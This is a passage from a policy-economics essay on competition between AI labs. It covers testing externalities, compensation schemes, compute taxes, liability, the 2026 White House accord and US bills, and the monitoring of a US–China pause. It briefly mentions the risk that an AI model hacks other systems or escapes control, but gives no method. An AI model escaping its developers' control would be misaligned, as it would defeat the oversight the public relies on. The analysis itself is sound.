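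This does not contradict the 1986 result, since an economy can pass the test and still be inefficient. In a footnote, Greenwald and Stiglitz distinguish marginal inefficiencies, which a small change can reduce, from structural ones, where the economy is in a worse equilibrium than another it could have reached. Their theorem concerns the marginal kind. To judge a large change in norms, one has to estimate total gains and losses, as in the example of Lab A's early launch, because knowing that caution has fallen a little is not enough.

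The last assumption, that all profits stay inside the economy, fails for any single country. Suppose Lab A is American and all its rivals are foreign. Of the $5 million that customers gain, $3 million goes to Americans, who also bear $3 million of the $9 million in expected harm. These offset each other, so the United States gains $8 million overall, which is Lab A's profit. The rest of the world loses $12 million, and the total is still −$4 million. A US government that counted only its own residents would therefore welcome the launch. The same problem arises when a shared standard falls, even if no sales move between labs, because a country that bears a third of the risk may ignore the other two-thirds.

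### When a release shows that a risk was overrated

A release may also give labs a good reason to be less cautious. Suppose every lab spends ten weeks testing for a danger that barely exists. Lab A releases its model after two weeks of testing, its rivals learn from the release that the danger was tiny, and they drop most of those tests. This drop in caution makes people better off because most of the testing was wasted.

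Greenwald and Stiglitz's framework allows for this. They discuss traders who learn about the world from market prices, and note that the information available to each person acts like a *z*-variable. Lab A's release can inform other labs in the same way, and Lab A isn't paid for what they learn. So labs may sometimes release too late, just as they may sometimes release too early. A fall in caution is a net harm only if the extra expected harm, judged on the best evidence, exceeds what customers gain and labs save.

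A trouble-free release is stronger evidence of safety when any danger would become visible quickly. If a model gives bad legal advice in one conversation out of a thousand, a month of public use will expose the problem many times. A month without a rare disaster is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new type of model is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible accident in its first month. After a month without an accident, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to about 9.5 per cent. If a dangerous model had a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible accident within a year, a year without one would lower that probability from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

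Labs that halve their tests after one quiet month are therefore probably responding to something other than evidence of safety, such as lost sales or a fear that other labs will hurry. A lab could also reassure its rivals by publishing its test results before releasing the model, which would expose the public to less risk. Tests cannot fully replace experience, because millions of users find problems that testers miss.

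In the earlier example, suppose Lab A's launch reveals that the danger is only a third of what labs had believed. The same cuts in testing then add $3 million to expected harm instead of $9 million, and the total is +$2 million instead of −$4 million. But Lab A had to decide before it knew this. If both levels of danger were equally likely, the launch was worth −$1 million on average, so it was not a sensible risk even if it turned out well. The information could still justify the launch if labs would respond to bad news by restoring their tests before much harm occurred.

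## Whether a government could make everyone better off

When firms in a market ignore some of the harm they cause, there is room for improvement, but a government still has to find the improvement and carry it out, and sceptics doubt that real governments can. In "Information and Efficiency" (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who concluded that a government should step in because a real market was worse than an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana approach" and argued that they should instead compare the market with the government that people would actually get.

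Greenwald and Stiglitz answer the part of this objection that concerns what officials know, because the planner in their test knows no more than the traders do. Their theorem answers doubts about what officials would do less well, because it assumes a planner who wants only to help and can pass any tax, while real legislators face elections and lobbying.

Officials know less about AI than labs do. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts and that much of AI oversight lacks funding. Greenwald and Stiglitz answer a similar worry by arguing that officials sometimes need only one number. To judge a tax on alcohol, they need to know whether accidents fall, not why each driver drank. Officials could likewise judge a rule on AI testing by counting data leaks before and after it takes effect. But this reply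 is weakest for catastrophes, where the stakes are highest, because nobody can count events that have not happened.

A government can also tax or regulate a whole market, which private firms cannot do. A fire insurer cannot see how many candles each customer buys, but a government can tax every candle sold. No lab can make its rivals test their models for longer, but a government can require it of all labs by law, including labs that do not exist yet.

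Another worry is capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Labs do try to shape those rules. Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* how OpenAI published a full framework for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

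Regulatory capture can also make rules too strict, because an expensive licence keeps newcomers out. The Trump administration had this in mind when it accused AI companies of "moat-digging". These episodes are evidence of what labs want from Congress, but Congress has not given it to them. By December, Congress had stronger bills to consider than Anthropic's draft.

### Bargaining without a government

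The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that people can often settle a harm between themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample $100 worth of a farmer's crops each year, and a fence would cost $60 a year. The rancher will build the fence if the law makes him pay for the damage, and otherwise the farmer will build it. Coase knew that bargaining takes time and money, but he stressed that government action is costly too, so it is sometimes best to leave a harm alone.

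In the earlier example, Lab A gained $8 million by launching early, its rivals lost $8 million, customers gained $5 million, and the expected harm to the public rose by $9 million. Lab A and the customers would together accept at least $13 million to give up the launch, and the rivals and the public would together pay up to $17 million to stop it. A payment between those amounts could, in principle, leave all of them better off.

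But the public's $9 million is about a tenth of a cent per person on Earth. Collecting it would cost more than that, and anyone who refused to pay would be just as safe as those who paid. Without the public, the rivals would offer at most $8 million, which only matches what Lab A would give up. The payment would probably also break competition law, because it would keep a rival's product off the market.

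Future entrants are a further problem because a lab founded next year cannot sign this year's agreement. It could launch early or ask for $8 million not to. If the older labs paid, more companies would form just to collect the money.

Bargaining works better between a lab and a chip owner, who know each other and already sign contracts. *A Market Based Solution to Price Externalities* (Kilenthong and Townsend, 2014) builds on this idea with a scheme in which traders sign up in advance for one of several exchanges, each with its own future price. Traders whose dealings would push that price up buy rights from traders whose dealings would push it down. The rights in each exchange must add up to zero, which ensures that supply meets demand at the promised price.

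In the earlier example, a 10-cent cut in next year's boom rent was worth $75,000 to the small lab and cost the chip owner $50,000. Suppose one exchange offers a boom rent 10 cents lower than another. The lab could pay 6 cents for each of its million chip-hours to join the cheaper exchange, and the owner would receive that $60,000 for joining it too. The lab would gain $15,000 and the owner $10,000, and no official would have to work out the right subsidy. Kilenthong and Townsend show that such exchanges can reach constrained efficiency in many kinds of economies, including those with missing insurance or borrowing limits.

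The scheme needs a register of traders, and members of one exchange must not trade with members of another. Kilenthong and Townsend think modern financial markets could enforce this. Enforcement would be harder for chips, which some renters already sublet. A lab that could sublet cheap chips from a member during a boom would have no reason to pay for rights. The scheme also would not protect the public from a dangerous model, because that harm does not come through a price.

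### Compensating the losers

Slower releases would hurt many people. Shareholders and staff of the leading labs would wait longer for profits. Owners of chips and data centres would earn less rent, and some of them have large debts to repay. Programmers and other heavy users would wait longer for better tools, and some patients would wait longer for treatments that better AI might have helped to find. For slower releases to be a Pareto improvement, the government would have to ensure that all these people were compensated.

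Labs and chip owners are few and well known, so a government could pay them directly. Users are harder to compensate, because officials cannot tell who lost the most. If officials offered money to anyone who claimed to be a heavy user, everyone would claim to be one. But they can compensate heavy users by lowering the price of something those users buy more of.

Suppose, with invented figures, that slower releases reduce risk by an amount worth $30 a year to each of 10 million households, but that waiting costs the million heavy users among them $50 each. A heavy user buys ten units of cloud storage a year, and every other household buys one. The government subsidises storage by $2.50 a unit and pays for the subsidy with an equal charge on every household.

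| | Each heavy user | Each other household |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | +$30.00 | +$30.00 |
| Waiting for better AI | −$50.00 | $0 |
| Subsidy on storage | +$25.00 | +$2.50 |
| Equal charge | −$4.75 | −$4.75 |
| Total | +$0.25 | +$27.75 |

Everyone gains, although the government does not know which households are heavy users. (The table ignores the small loss from people buying storage that is worth less to them than it costs.)

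One subsidy is enough here because there are only two classes of household. Greenwald and Stiglitz consider a government that knows what each class is like but not who belongs to it. They find that it can generally make a Pareto improvement in an inefficient economy if there are more taxable goods than classes. With six classes and seven goods, it would use five taxes to keep five of the classes exactly as well off as before, then change a sixth tax, adjusting the other five, until it raised some revenue. The model measures prices in the seventh good.

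A modern economy has thousands of goods, so six classes would be manageable. But if everyone loses a different amount, there are as many classes as people, and the condition fails. The classes must also buy different things. If patients waiting for a cure buy the same groceries and phones as healthy people, a government can't target them with taxes on goods. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge that a government needs far more information when it has to compensate people in this way.

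Before anyone knows who will fall ill, each person has some chance of needing a treatment that slower AI would delay and some chance of dying in a disaster that slower AI would prevent. A delay could therefore make everyone better off in expectation, even though some people would later turn out to have lost by it.

Nearly every law leaves someone worse off. A limit on smoke hurts the workshop's owner, and governments seldom compensate him. Many economists therefore ask only whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Greenwald and Stiglitz think this test has a serious flaw, because it ignores whether a government knows enough to make the payments.

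### Matching the remedy to the fault

A measure that corrects one fault may do nothing about another.

| Measure | Fault it corrects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on compute | Outsiders bear some of the cost of computing | Hits safe and dangerous uses alike |
| Subsidised compute for safety research | Most people who benefit from the research do not pay for it | Labs may relabel other work as safety |
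| Disclosure and audits | Customers cannot see caution | Customers care little about harm to others |
| Liability | Labs do not pay for all the harm they cause | A lab cannot pay for a catastrophe |
| Common rule on release | A lab that waits alone loses sales | Officials must choose the right delay |
| Permission to coordinate | Competition law discourages joint safety work | Labs may use it to raise prices |
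| Markets for price effects | Missing insurance and borrowing limits | Members must not trade outside their exchange |

A tax on compute is easy to collect, but it charges every use the same rate. Suppose a chip-hour of capability research does 30 cents of harm to outsiders, a chip-hour of serving customers does 2 cents of harm, and a chip-hour of safety research does 50 cents of good. A tax of 10 cents per chip-hour is then too low for capability research and too high for serving customers, and it taxes safety research when it should subsidize it. This is one reason why making compute more expensive does not always make AI safer.

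Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already measure electricity use, but that deciding which use counts as AI is harder, and that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. On the other hand, tax offices already exist, and Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority when other bills would need a larger one. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

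Faivre and Cen stress that taxes can also redistribute money or pay for regulators. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the public a stake in large AI companies. The tax would give a lab little reason to be more careful, because it would not depend on what the lab did next. But it could help compensate people who lose from AI.

Some price effects call for a narrower remedy than a tax. If a data centre reserves grid capacity and then does not use it, the power company may charge other customers for the unused lines. Ohio therefore makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. The rule targets this cost, which could otherwise fall on people who had no part in the data centre's decision, and leaves ordinary price rises alone.

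Subsidised chips would make more safety research possible, but labs may respond to greater safety by moving faster. Gan calculates that if safety research became more productive, racing labs would speed up and undo 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The subsidy would still help, though less than if a rule also fixed the labs' speed.

Published audits can benefit careful labs if customers trust the results. In the earlier example of five labs, such an audit would make thorough tests profitable. But a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one, so customers may be right not to trust the result.

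Liability makes a lab take into account harm to people who are not its customers, but only up to what it can pay. If a disaster would cost $9 trillion and the lab is worth $900 billion, the threat of a lawsuit makes it take into account only a tenth of the harm. Requiring labs to carry insurance could raise that share, but no insurer could cover the whole loss.

Full liability can also make a lab too cautious if the lab earns only part of its product's benefit. In an earlier example, an accident would cost society $5 billion, and a safe release would be worth $5 billion, of which the lab would earn $1 billion. If the lab must either release the model now or abandon it, society gains on average from a release whenever the chance of an accident is below one-half. A lab liable for the full $5 billion would release only if the chance were below one-sixth.

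A release rule that applies to all labs, such as a minimum testing time, protects a careful lab from losing sales to a hasty one. In the game where two labs chose between 4 and 12 weeks of tests, a 12-week minimum would raise each lab's profit from $6 million to $10 million. Neither would want to go back to having no rule, so the rule would cost little to enforce.

Greenwald and Stiglitz make a related point about rationing. A limit slightly below what a person would choose barely hurts her, because she hardly wanted the last unit, but it may still matter to others. Suppose a lab would choose 69 days of tests, and the law requires 70. The lab loses almost nothing, since it was nearly indifferent between 69 and 70, while the public gets an extra day of protection. The lab's loss grows faster than the number of extra days, so this argument does not support a long delay.

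Officials would also have to revise the rule as they learned more, or labs would keep testing for dangers that had turned out to be tiny. A rule on public releases would not cover a model that a lab was still training or was using only internally.

### Cooperation under competition law

Labs could do some joint work without a new rule if they were confident it was legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes how labs might test each other's models, share accident reports, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The labs worry that a court might see such cooperation as an illegal agreement between competitors. Until 2024, the two American competition authorities had joint guidelines stating that consumers could benefit from competitors working together. Anthropic asked regulators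 that year to clarify what labs may do together on safety.

The law has not stopped all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have a voluntary agreement to share information. Sharing a way to test for dangerous skills does not reduce what labs sell, but agreeing to delay a product does, and Felstead lists such limits on output among the main legal concerns.

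Suppose a joint delay would cost customers $30 million and raise labs' profits by $10 million, because the labs could charge more for their current models. If the delay prevented $50 million of expected harm, people would be $30 million better off in total. If it prevented only $5 million, they would be $15 million worse off. The labs would gain the same $10 million in both cases, so they should not be the ones to decide whether the delay is worthwhile.

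Felstead proposes giving labs more certainty through official guidance or new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research. A law could protect the sharing of tests and accident reports outright but allow a joint delay only if an official had judged the danger large enough. Or Congress could impose the delay itself.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

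- Internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
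- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that several of the measures were already in place. The accord mentions that laws may eventually follow but creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei said it was only "a start".

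On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team and hire an auditor. There is no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for standards on controls and for board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

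The accord may help company boards learn of problems sooner. But it does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, so customers still cannot tell which labs are careful. It also leaves the labs' reasons to race unchanged, as Gan's model implies. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included consumer groups and AI safety organisations had asked the Senate for mandatory audits and government safety standards. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

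Congress has been slower. In July, members of both parties introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

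*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
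| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |
| Can limit the pace of AI progress | No | No | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act mainly addresses hidden quality. The MONITOR Act is closer to a common rule on release. It would make government approval compulsory. The June 2026 executive order described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* set up only a voluntary review before release. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to restrain the race, because officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

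Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner. None of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027.

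### Labs outside the rule's reach

An American law would not bind a lab in China. How much protection it gave would therefore depend partly on how quickly Chinese labs could match the models it held back.

Suppose an American rule holds back a model with dangerous hacking skills for nine months, and a downloadable Chinese model matches it after six. For the last three months, the rule leaves customers worse off but does little to stop attackers, who can use the Chinese model. The rule may still reduce the danger that the American model escapes control.

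The Chinese lab might need longer than six months, however, because followers learn from leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that starts six months behind:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *δ* is about 0.106 a month, so the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At the start, this learning accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and takes 12 months to catch up.

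A national rule can still backfire. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage. A rule that spread the delay more evenly would give the follower less time to catch up at that stage.

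An agreement between the two countries would avoid the problem if each could verify that the other was complying. Each would gain from a joint pause but would gain more by secretly continuing, so both would have to pay for monitoring. Gan finds that a pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Both countries may also keep racing because neither wants to stop alone.

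Monitoring has to become stricter during the pause because chips keep accumulating, which lets a country that cheats catch up faster and gives the other less time to respond. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start would need only 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive once catching up takes less than 6.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | How long the pause can last |
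|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed an American and Chinese pause of five years, much longer than any of these. Gan's figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains, so they are better evidence that cheaper monitoring prolongs an agreement than of how long one would last. The result also depends on how quickly the follower could catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

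Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor such a pause. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines only whether chip tracking, inspections and export controls are technically feasible, and it leaves out ordinary consumer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is secretly doing forbidden research, which is harder to spot than a data centre. Even counting chips is difficult. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether chips sold to a company called Megaspeed had ended up in China. Huang said he had not known of any diversion, as Hashim and colleagues report.
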